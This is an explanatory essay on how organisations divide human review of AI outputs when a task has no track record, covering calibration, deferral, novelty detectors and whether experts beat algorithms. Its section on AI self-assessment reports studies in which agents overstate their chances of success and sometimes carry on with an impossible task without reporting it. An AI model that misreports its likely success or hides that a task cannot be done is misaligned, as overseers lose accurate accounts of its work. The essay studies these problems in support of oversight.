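# Allocating human oversight to AI tasks that lack historical training data

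## What is missing when a task has no historical data

Human oversight of an AI system means people checking, correcting, approving or stopping what the system does. No organisation has enough people to check everything, so each one that uses AI has to choose which outputs go to a person first and which take effect unseen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online fraud detection, where a model handles most of the thousands of daily purchases and human analysts review a small fraction, perhaps the most difficult 5%. Organisations usually make this choice using a track record of past cases in which someone can compare the AI's output with a known correct answer.

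A task is unprecedented if the AI had few or no relevant training examples for it, or if nobody has measured how well the AI performs on it. People still have to decide who checks what. In a common arrangement called expert-in-the-loop, someone who knows the field takes part in all or selected cases before the result takes effect. Escalation means passing a case or an action to a person under a stated rule, and deferral means that the person makes the whole decision instead of the AI. All of these arrangements depend on having some idea of which cases are worth the expert's time and whether the expert will do better than the AI.

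An invented example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Doctors have recently described a new disease, and an AI recommends whether to refer each patient who shows signs of it to a specialist centre. Of the 1,000 cases that arrive each month, specialists can properly examine 200, which is the review budget. Each review counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each uncorrected wrong recommendation counts as a loss of 50, whether it sends a healthy patient to the centre or keeps a sick one away. Treating the two mistakes as equal is a simplification, since they rarely do equal harm.

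Suppose the specialists pick their 200 cases at random and correct every error they find. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, they find about two errors a month and save 100 units, but the reviews cost 200. If it is wrong in 20% of cases, they find about 40 and save 2,000 units for the same cost. In the first month, nobody knows which error rate is closer to the truth. Hospitals that screen their records for rare diseases face a similar constraint. *Reimagining care of people living with rare diseases with artificial intelligence* (Groza, Baynam and Jamuar, 2026) notes that they have to set the alert threshold so that the flagged patients do not overwhelm the staff who must review them.

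### Three gaps that share a name

"No historical data" can mean that the model had no training examples, that the AI has no track record on the task, or that nobody knows how well people do it. These gaps often occur together, but each prevents a different decision.

A lack of training examples puts in doubt whether an AI should be given a task at all. In the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a competition for diagnostic algorithms, the best entry reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses, so that common ones do not dominate) of 82.0% on a familiar kind of dataset, but only 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety of real clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, though image artefacts also affected performance. A lack of examples does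 not prove that a model is incompetent, since general-purpose models do many things for which nobody prepared examples. But it removes the usual reason to expect competence, and only measuring the model's performance can replace that reason.

Without a track record, nobody can measure how well an AI performs a task or make a reasoned choice about how much of its work to review. Tests before release only partly fill this gap. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A track record does not build up automatically once the system is running, either. Correct answers can arrive late, as *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, points out, and some never arrive.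 Leitão and colleagues give the example of a shop declining a purchase, after which nobody will find out whether it was fraudulent. In the referral example, a sick patient whom the AI does not refer, and whom no specialist sees, may not appear in the statistics at all.

The lack of a record of human performance is the easiest gap to overlook, because people tend to assume that it is safe to send a difficult case to an expert. Without a record of how experts perform on the task, nobody can tell whether handing over a case will improve the decision, worsen it or leave it unchanged, or which expert to choose. Even specialists in AI measurement often lack this record. METR (2026) measures AI ability by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete. Its January 2026 test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and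 relied on estimates for the rest. Even the measured times don't show how often people get the answer right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to report the number and qualifications of the people in their human baseline and how they were recruited, or to explain why they have no baseline and offer another point of reference.

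When all the relevant records exist, dividing work between AI and people is close to arithmetic. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI model and 475 paid participants judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and they held a reference answer for every sentence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the participants' majority vote 80.6%, but on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Giving those 280 to the people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. Without the reference answers and human ratings, the researchers would have known that the AI was unsure about those 280 sentences but not how often it was wrong, and they would have had no reason to think that people would do better.

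Learned deferral, a rule trained on past AI and human answers to predict which of the two will be right on a case, needs all of this before it can start. Its training data pair each case with the correct answer and the expert's answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that collecting expert answers for a whole dataset can be prohibitively expensive. In the referral example, a thousand such answers would use up the review budget for five months. Fewer may be enough. In the tests reported in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), about 50 answers from each expert closed most of the performance gap with a system that had complete expert records. However, each expert had to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given type of case, and experts facing a new disease may well be less consistent.

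### Confidence is no substitute for a record

When records are missing, the AI's own statement of how sure it is is hard to rely on, because nobody can check its calibration without a track record of true answers. Stated confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated system gives an 80% chance of needing referral, 80% do need it. In symbols, Pr[Y = 1 | P(X) = p] = p for every probability p that the system uses, where P(X) is the probability it states for case X, and Y is 1 when the true answer is yes.

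Calibration on other tasks is a poor guide to calibration on a new one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models and found an average stated confidence of 88% against 79% correct answers. The gap depended heavily on difficulty, probably because accuracy falls faster than stated confidence as questions get harder. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, they claimed 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the better ones were already close to well calibrated. Across the whole lifespan test, models sold as reasoning models averaged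 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, but one would expect it on an unprecedented task that is also difficult.

*CALIBER* (2026) presents a training method that makes the confidence models state before and after reasoning better calibrated. Training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on two question sets of a different kind, GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper treats a third set, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme departure from the training data, and acknowledges that calibration outside the training data remains a challenge.

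Even if the human and the AI were both perfectly calibrated, we still wouldn't know whom to believe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining several parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some settings, be less accurate than the least accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party. It can safely depart from that party only when another is completely certain. Thirty cases from the invented example, again with made-up figures, show how a sensible rule can fail.

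| Cases | AI's probability that referral is needed | Specialist's probability | Patients who truly need referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. The AI gives 0.8 to fifteen patients, of whom twelve need referral, and the specialist gives 0.2 to fifteen, of whom three do. If each answers yes above 0.5, each gets 25 of the 30 right. If the clinic instead follows whichever party is more confident, meaning further from 0.5, it gets 24 right, because the more confident party is wrong in six of the ten cases where they disagree. A clinic that had recorded both parties' answers and the outcomes for the same patients would notice this, follow the less confident party in those ten cases, and get 26 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing this kind of improvement requires either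 such a joint record or some assurance that the parties' judgements are independent. Independence is hard to assure when a human and an AI are looking at the same patient.

### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

A probability of 50% can reflect either chance or ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in a dictionary, while the result of the toss is unknown until the coin lands. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. More training data can reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric kind.

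The distinction between an AI's ignorance and a question the evidence cannot settle matters when the AI can decline to answer, wait or look for more information. Escalating to a human is a way of declining. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction may not matter when someone must answer immediately, since they should then act on the probability wherever it came from. If a patient's symptoms really do leave the matter open, a specialist who sees only those symptoms will do no better than the AI, and the review is wasted. If the AI is merely ignorant, the specialist may know the answer. A single confidence score does not separate these two situations, and it can miss ignorance entirely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that misclassified two pictures while reporting certainties of 83% and 88%.

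The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move. Two groups of patients who look alike on one measurement may separate cleanly on a second, such as a blood test, so what seemed like chance was due to missing information. For this reason, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats what is reducible as depending heavily on what one defines as knowledge. For oversight, that means asking what information the reviewer can see, or what tests they can order, that the AI cannot.

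### New tasks, rare cases and changed surroundings

Some situations described as having no data have plenty of the wrong kind, because the cases now arriving differ from those the AI was trained or tested on. Such a change is called distribution shift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of a laboratory that buys new instruments, so that its readings move while the patients stay the same. It classes this as a change in the inputs. It also describes a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which can happen when a new treatment guideline alters what happens to patients with the same readings. The frequency of the outcome can change too. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, these changes tend to occur together, and a shift may have taken place even when no difference between two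 datasets is visible. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* observes that a large change in the inputs can be harmless.

A familiar task in changed surroundings therefore has a track record, but the record describes earlier conditions. Testing a model on held-out data, or even at another hospital, estimates its performance under conditions like those of the test, and *Validation is not enough* argues that these conditions rarely persist in clinical use. The old record is still useful for measuring what has changed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* investigated a risk score used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration, and could measure how much each input and the outcome rate had changed because years of earlier records were available for comparison.

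When a rare case arises within a familiar task, the AI's overall record is current and may be excellent, but it is almost no guide to how the AI will handle that case. If a certain presentation makes up 1% of a clinic's patients and the AI gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The human record may be more informative, since a specialist somewhere may have seen forty such patients.

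A new task has no earlier record to adjust and perhaps no such specialist to call. The invented disease starts with all three gaps, but by the eighth month the specialists will have examined 1,400 cases. If a child then turns up when all earlier patients were adults, that is a rare case. If the hospital switches to a different blood test, the surroundings have changed, and the 1,400 reviewed cases show how the AI performed with the old test.

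## Finding out whether a task or a case is new to the system

In the referral example, the child and the new blood test are easy to notice because a clinic records ages and knows when it changes a test. Many other changes are harder to see. An AI usually returns an answer for an unfamiliar patient in the same form as for a familiar one, so people have to check deliberately for novelty, both before giving the AI a task and as each case arrives.

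### Judging a task when the training data are secret

If a developer publishes its training data, a clinic can search them for examples of the task. If the data are secret, the easiest first step is to compare the intended use with uses that somebody has tested. The clinic lists the inputs, the patients they describe, the answer the AI must give and how the testers established the right answer, and marks every difference. Suppose the developer reports good results in referring adults with a known lung disease. The new task has the same kind of input and the same yes-or-no answer, but different signs should decide the referral. That difference probably matters more than the similarities, because the earlier results depended on using the right signs.

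A small blind test on fresh cases gives more direct evidence. The clinic collects unpublished cases and asks experts to answer them without seeing the AI's answers, because experts who have seen those may drift towards them. It then removes the names from both sets of answers and gives them to a marker who can establish the truth, because a marker who knows which answers came from a machine may be harsher or kinder to them.

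*Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* compared four language models with experts and non-experts on a new multiple-choice exam, written so that the questions could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-4, released in 2023, did better on average than the professional medical physicists. However, radiation physics is an established subject, so the exam posed new questions within a familiar task. Small tests also give limited evidence. An AI that is wrong in 10% of cases has about a 4% chance of getting through thirty cases without an error (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a clean result on thirty cases rules out a very poor AI but does not show that the AI is good.

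When fresh cases are scarce, testers can alter familiar ones. If an AI has learned the reasoning a task requires, changes that preserve that reasoning should not affect its accuracy much. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark. They replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six language models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

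All six models did worse on the altered questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their scores fell least. Bedi and colleagues take the declines as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. A milder explanation is that rejecting every listed answer is harder than recognising a correct one. The study did not give the altered questions to clinicians, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen. The sample is also small, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Even so, the altered questions revealed a difference between two models that had each answered 63 of the original questions correctly. One got 57 of the altered questions right, and the other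 got 40.

The choice of alteration matters. In one test in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, the researchers only shuffled the order of the answer options, and all five models still averaged above 80%. One of them, o1-preview, beat the majority vote of a group of medical physicists. Shuffling can expose a model that has memorised the position of the right answer, but not much else. For the referral task, it would be more useful to take cases of a familiar disease and change the finding that should decide the referral. If the AI's recommendation stays the same, there is little reason to expect it to use the deciding findings in a new disease.

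### Measuring how unusual a case is

Once the AI has the task, software can compare every incoming case with past ones. A distance-based detector turns each case into a list of numbers, measures its distance from past cases, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a set limit. Suppose the clinic uses age and one blood marker. Its past patients have an average age of 50 with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 15, and an average marker level of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each difference from the average by the standard deviation puts both measurements on one scale. A patient aged 65 with a marker level of 4.5 is 1 standard deviation from the average in age and 0.5 in the marker, so the overall distance is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1. A six-year-old with a marker level of 4 has a distance of about 2.9 and would set off an alarm at a limit of 2.5. Working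 detectors often use hundreds of numbers taken from inside a neural network, and many measure the distance to the nearest past cases instead of the average.

The choice of numbers determines what the detector can pick up. Without age in the list, the six-year-old looks perfectly average.

Another kind of detector measures disagreement among several models. The clinic trains five models on the same past cases, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of them. The models tend to give similar answers for patients like those in the past cases because they have all fitted the same examples. Their answers can differ more for unfamiliar patients, where the data provides less guidance. Suppose the five models put the probability that a patient needs referral at 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. The average is 0.44, the same as if they had answered 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45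 and 0.46. The wide spread suggests that the models had too little relevant training data, while the narrow one suggests that some similar past patients needed referral and others didn't. But models trained on the same data can also have the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both approaches measure something other than novelty. A familiar kind of patient can leave models uncertain if the symptoms are ambiguous, or lie far from the rest of the data because of one extreme but harmless reading. They also argue that larger models, more data, better estimates of a model's ignorance and hybrids of the two approaches do not remove the mismatch. This is a strong objection to treating an alarm as proof that a case is new, but a weaker one if an alarm only prompts a person to look, since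 an uncertain but familiar case may deserve a review anyway. New cases that set off no alarm are a more serious problem.

### Turning a score into a false-alarm rate

A distance of 2.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how often familiar patients score that high. The conformal p-value answers this by ranking the new case among past ones:

p = (1 + number of past cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

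*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The clinic splits its past cases in two and uses one part to build the score. It then scores the n cases in the other part and the new case, and counts how many of those n cases score as at least as unusual as the new one. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any score, including a distance or the spread among five models.

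The number of past cases limits how small p can be. With 19 past cases, even the most unusual patient gets p = 1/20 = 0.05, so an alarm set at 1% could never go off. A 1% alarm level needs at least 99 past cases, because 1/100 = 0.01. If 3 of the 99 are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 4/100 = 0.04, which triggers an alarm at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Among 1,000 familiar patients a month, the 1% level produces about 10 false alarms and the 5% level about 50, which is a quarter of the invented clinic's review budget.

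The calculation assumes, as *ConfHit* (2026) states, that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A clinic breaks this condition if its past cases were chosen for review because they looked worrying. The comparison group then contains many unusual patients, so a truly new one hardly stands out. Picking cases for review at random avoids the problem, and 200 such cases would be enough for a 1% alarm, even with half set aside to build the score.

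The 5% is also an average over all the sets of past cases the clinic might have collected. With 19 cases and a 5% alarm level, there is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of the 19 falls among the most unusual tenth of familiar patients. The clinic will then keep getting false alarms on more than 10% of familiar patients. With 99 cases, the chance of a false alarm rate above 10% is about 2.5%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises the same concern about a related method that gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows in simulations how widely results vary when the comparison set is small. Bates and colleagues offer an adjusted p-value that holds for a chosen share of clinics, such as 90%, instead of on average, but it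 sometimes misses more new cases.

They also warn against pooling p-values without accounting for their dependence. A clinic might use Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, to test whether anything in a month's intake is new. This method assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same past cases. In large samples with three times as many incoming cases as past ones, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time.

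### Why no detector can promise to catch everything new

The p-value limits false alarms but not misses. If the clinic replaced its distance score with random numbers, the p-values would still be valid, but the detector would flag only about 5% of new cases, the same share as familiar ones. A method that did well at both would have errors that approached the lowest achievable level as familiar examples accumulated, whatever the new cases turned out to be. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method exists in several general settings.

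New cases are hard to detect because the training data contain only familiar ones. If some new cases look exactly like familiar ones, the best decision about cases with that appearance depends on what share of them are new, which can't be learned from the training data. Assuming that new and familiar cases never look alike does not fully solve the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) explains that infinitely many possibilities remain consistent with any finite set of examples. For example, if every past patient had a marker level between 2 and 6 and the next has 6.5, the past records fit both the possibility that the familiar disease can produce levels up to 7 and the possibility that any level above 6.2 indicates a new disease.

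Garov and Chaudhuri show that assuming a gap of known size between new cases and familiar ones restores the guarantee. Their method then becomes a distance detector, which accepts any case within that gap of a past one and flags the rest. With a gap of 1 and a past patient at 6, a level of 6.5 counts as familiar and a level of 8 sets off an alarm. As past cases accumulate, they fill in the familiar range and false alarms become rarer. But if the new disease produces levels around 6.3, the detector misses those patients and the guarantee no longer applies.

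Garov and Chaudhuri accept that detectors work reasonably well on standard benchmarks. They suggest that real data may have convenient properties, or that the methods may handle typical cases but not the worst ones. This is compatible with *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which finds that detection is achievable for images when new ones clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style, but advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

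The reply is fair, but the people who build a benchmark choose its new cases, and in many popular benchmarks those cases are clearly separated from the familiar ones, which makes them possible to detect. A new disease that resembles influenza would lack that separation. A clinic can run a more relevant test by removing every patient with one known disease from its past cases, rebuilding the detector, and counting how many of the removed patients set off an alarm. If only 30 out of 100 do, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a patient's disease is familiar.

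### Asking the AI whether it will succeed

A simpler option with a language model is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have tested this mainly on programming, including with agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine tasks in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half, which was the right proportion, while GPT 4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failing.

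The gap between predicted and actual success is wide on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs and then review the finished work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

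Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed, from 72% to 45%. Asking for an estimate partway through the work did not help much, because the GPT and Claude models usually became less confident as they went on, but by similar amounts whether or not the repair eventually worked.

Both studies used public benchmarks, so the models may have seen similar problems before. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar work by using tasks that combine skills from two fields. On these tasks, all 16 models had an average confidence above 0.73 but an accuracy below 0.54. Showing the models their own past scores did not significantly change how often they attempted tasks in their weak fields and got them wrong. An outside rule that restricted them in those fields cut such failures from 60% to 14.3%. However,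 declined or delegated tasks do not count as failures, so any rule that stops a model from acting will lower the failure rate. The rule also needs earlier test scores for each field, which an organisation doesn't have for an unprecedented task. The study is a single-author preprint and needs to be replicated.

A second model's opinion adds only limited information. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. One model's self-assessment predicted another model's results about as well as it predicted its own.

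Some signals are better than a model's stated confidence, but they depend on past results. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained a simple predictor on the internal activity of open models just after they read a trivia question. It predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than stated confidence did, but it did poorly on mathematics. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on the outcomes of its own attempts at a text-based game. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate shrank from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

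An accurate self-assessment helps only if the agent acts on it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report that the job is impossible, but agents sometimes recognise such a limit and carry on anyway.

### When the detectors disagree

If the distance detector flags a patient, the flag should stand even when five models agree on the answer and the AI reports 95% confidence. The models may all be extending the same past pattern to a patient it does not fit, and nobody has checked how accurate the AI's confidence is for patients like this one. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before work began, whether a repair would succeed, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

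If the models disagree about a patient whose distance from the training data is ordinary, the patient may have a familiar but difficult condition, or a new one that the detector's measurements don't capture. A specialist can look for information the measurements leave out, such as recent travel or an unusual rash.

A cautious starting point is to treat a case as new if any detector flags it. The escalation rules set how strong an alarm must be before a person takes over. Kaddour and colleagues found some support for caution, since when two estimates of success differed, the lower one was usually closer to the truth. But most of the repairs in their study failed, so a pessimistic guess would often have been right even without any insight. Where an AI is nearly always right, the same caution would mostly lead to unnecessary reviews.

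Flagging a patient whenever any detector does also uses up review capacity. Three detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to 150 of 1,000 familiar patients, which is three-quarters of what the invented clinic can review. Dividing the 5% among the detectors keeps the expected total to 50 at most. Each detector then flags a patient only if the p-value is 1/60 or less, which requires at least 59 past cases and makes it less likely to flag patients who really are new.

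The clinic can gradually learn which detectors are reliable by recording which ones raised an alarm and what the specialist found at every review. If alarms rise across many patients at once, as sepsis alerts did in some hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, staff should look for a change in conditions that could affect them all before examining patients one by one. Some of the 200 monthly reviews should go to randomly chosen patients whom no detector flagged, because otherwise the clinic cannot estimate how many cases new to the system all of its detectors miss.

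## Whether people judge unfamiliar cases better than the AI, and which people to ask

When a detector flags a patient in the referral example, the clinic passes the case to a specialist. This helps only if specialists are right about these patients more often than the AI. The earlier calculation assumed that specialists correct every error they find. Suppose instead that the AI and the specialists are each right in 80% of cases, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the specialist's answer always replaces the AI's. In 200 random reviews, the specialists correct 32 of the AI's 40 errors, but they also replace 32 of its 160 correct answers with wrong ones. The clinic spends 200 units on reviews and ends up with as many errors as before.

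### A decisive fact that the formula leaves out

The best-known argument for human judgement comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly favoured formulas. In a 1954 book, he imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula, but a person can work out how one would affect a trip to the cinema without having seen an example.

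New tasks probably involve many such facts. A patient may mention just returning from the town where the outbreak began, and the AI will miss this if its input form has no field for travel. But the argument works only if the person knows what the fact implies. Everyone knows that a broken leg will probably rule out an evening out, but in the first month of a new disease nobody knows what a swollen lymph node implies. The argument also doesn't show that people have an advantage over a general-purpose AI that can read the same notes, since that AI may draw the same conclusion about the leg.

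*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) tested whether people notice a machine's mistakes in real work. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which used county records to estimate the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the score for removal reached 18, the software marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigation.

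A software fault then allowed a comparison that would have been unethical to arrange on purpose. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, excluding calls the county was legally required to investigate.

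Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the software had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The home visits supported these choices. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Scores that were too high made little difference to the workers' decisions outside the top range.

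This is good evidence that people can notice a machine's errors, but the circumstances favoured them. The workers heard the calls and could open the records that the software had misread, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a key reason for the result. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so only the tool's errors were new to them. Specialists facing a new disease can examine the patient, but they lack years of practice with that disease. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and even the recalculated score was only an estimate of risk.

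### Why overriding often makes decisions worse

Bail judges in the United States can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Comparing judges with the algorithm fairly is hard, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done, and a strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. To get around this, researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at each judge's release rate, as described in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the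 algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Arithmetic partly explains why so few people succeed. When the answer is yes or no, an override either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one, so overrides help only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases chosen. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 150 that look suspicious. If the AI is wrong in 45 of them, the reviewer is good at finding errors, since 30% of the chosen cases are errors compared with 10% overall. But the reviewer corrects 45 answers and spoils 105, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Another reviewer overrides only the 20 cases with a decisive fact, 18 of which the AI got wrong, and accuracy rises to 91.6%. It is easier to improve on a weaker AI by overriding it, because more of its answers are wrong.

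Older research also favours formulas. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because people give different answers to the same case on different days. In one experiment, a researcher built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

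These results are weaker evidence about unprecedented tasks than they appear. Kahneman and Klein note that a formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change. An AI on an unprecedented task lacks the similar cases, although a general-purpose model has knowledge from other fields that the old formulas lacked. The 136 studies show that people often judge less accurately than a machine that has relevant data. When neither has such data, which of them judges better depends more on what experts can apply from earlier work.

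### What experts need before their intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about expert intuition but settled on two conditions for trusting it. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Investors who pick individual stocks fail the first, because any public sign that predicted a share's future price would already have changed the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise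 emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

A new disease may well meet the first condition, since illnesses usually follow patterns, but in the first month no specialist can have met the second. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The physics of fire is the same, but the crew have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

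People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if a clinic gives a confirmatory test only to referred patients, a specialist who misses every mild case will never find out and may grow more confident over time.

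Kahneman and Klein argue that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An expert's confidence doesn't show where that skill ends, because people can't reliably tell whether their hunches come from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Experts are often better at noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern, which Kahneman and Klein treat as a mark of real expertise. On a new task, then, a specialist's remark that a patient's symptoms match no known disease probably deserves more trust than the same specialist's guess at a diagnosis. The remark also gives the clinic a reason to order more tests.

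### Puzzles that are new to everyone

People might still have a general advantage with unfamiliar problems, because they can learn from very few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions and tests for AI reasoning, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this kind of learning. Its game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Humans solve all the environments.

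Any lead people have on such puzzles can shrink as AI models improve, so a clinic that compares its specialists with an AI should repeat the comparison when the model or the software around it changes.

But puzzles of this kind are a poor model of expert work. The game responds to every move, so the player can try something and adjust, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a referral was right. The game also contains everything needed to solve it, but a specialist may have to think of asking about a patient's travels. We can learn little about specialists from the human result either, because the games require no professional knowledge. Nor does humans solving every environment necessarily mean that each person solves them all.

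### Finding experts for a task that has none

Fields that look close can have different cues, so the usual advice to ask experts from the nearest field can fail. Researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses found that a few signs of infection in newborns were the opposite of those in adults. A specialist in adult infections would have seemed an obvious person to ask, but could have confidently misread those signs.

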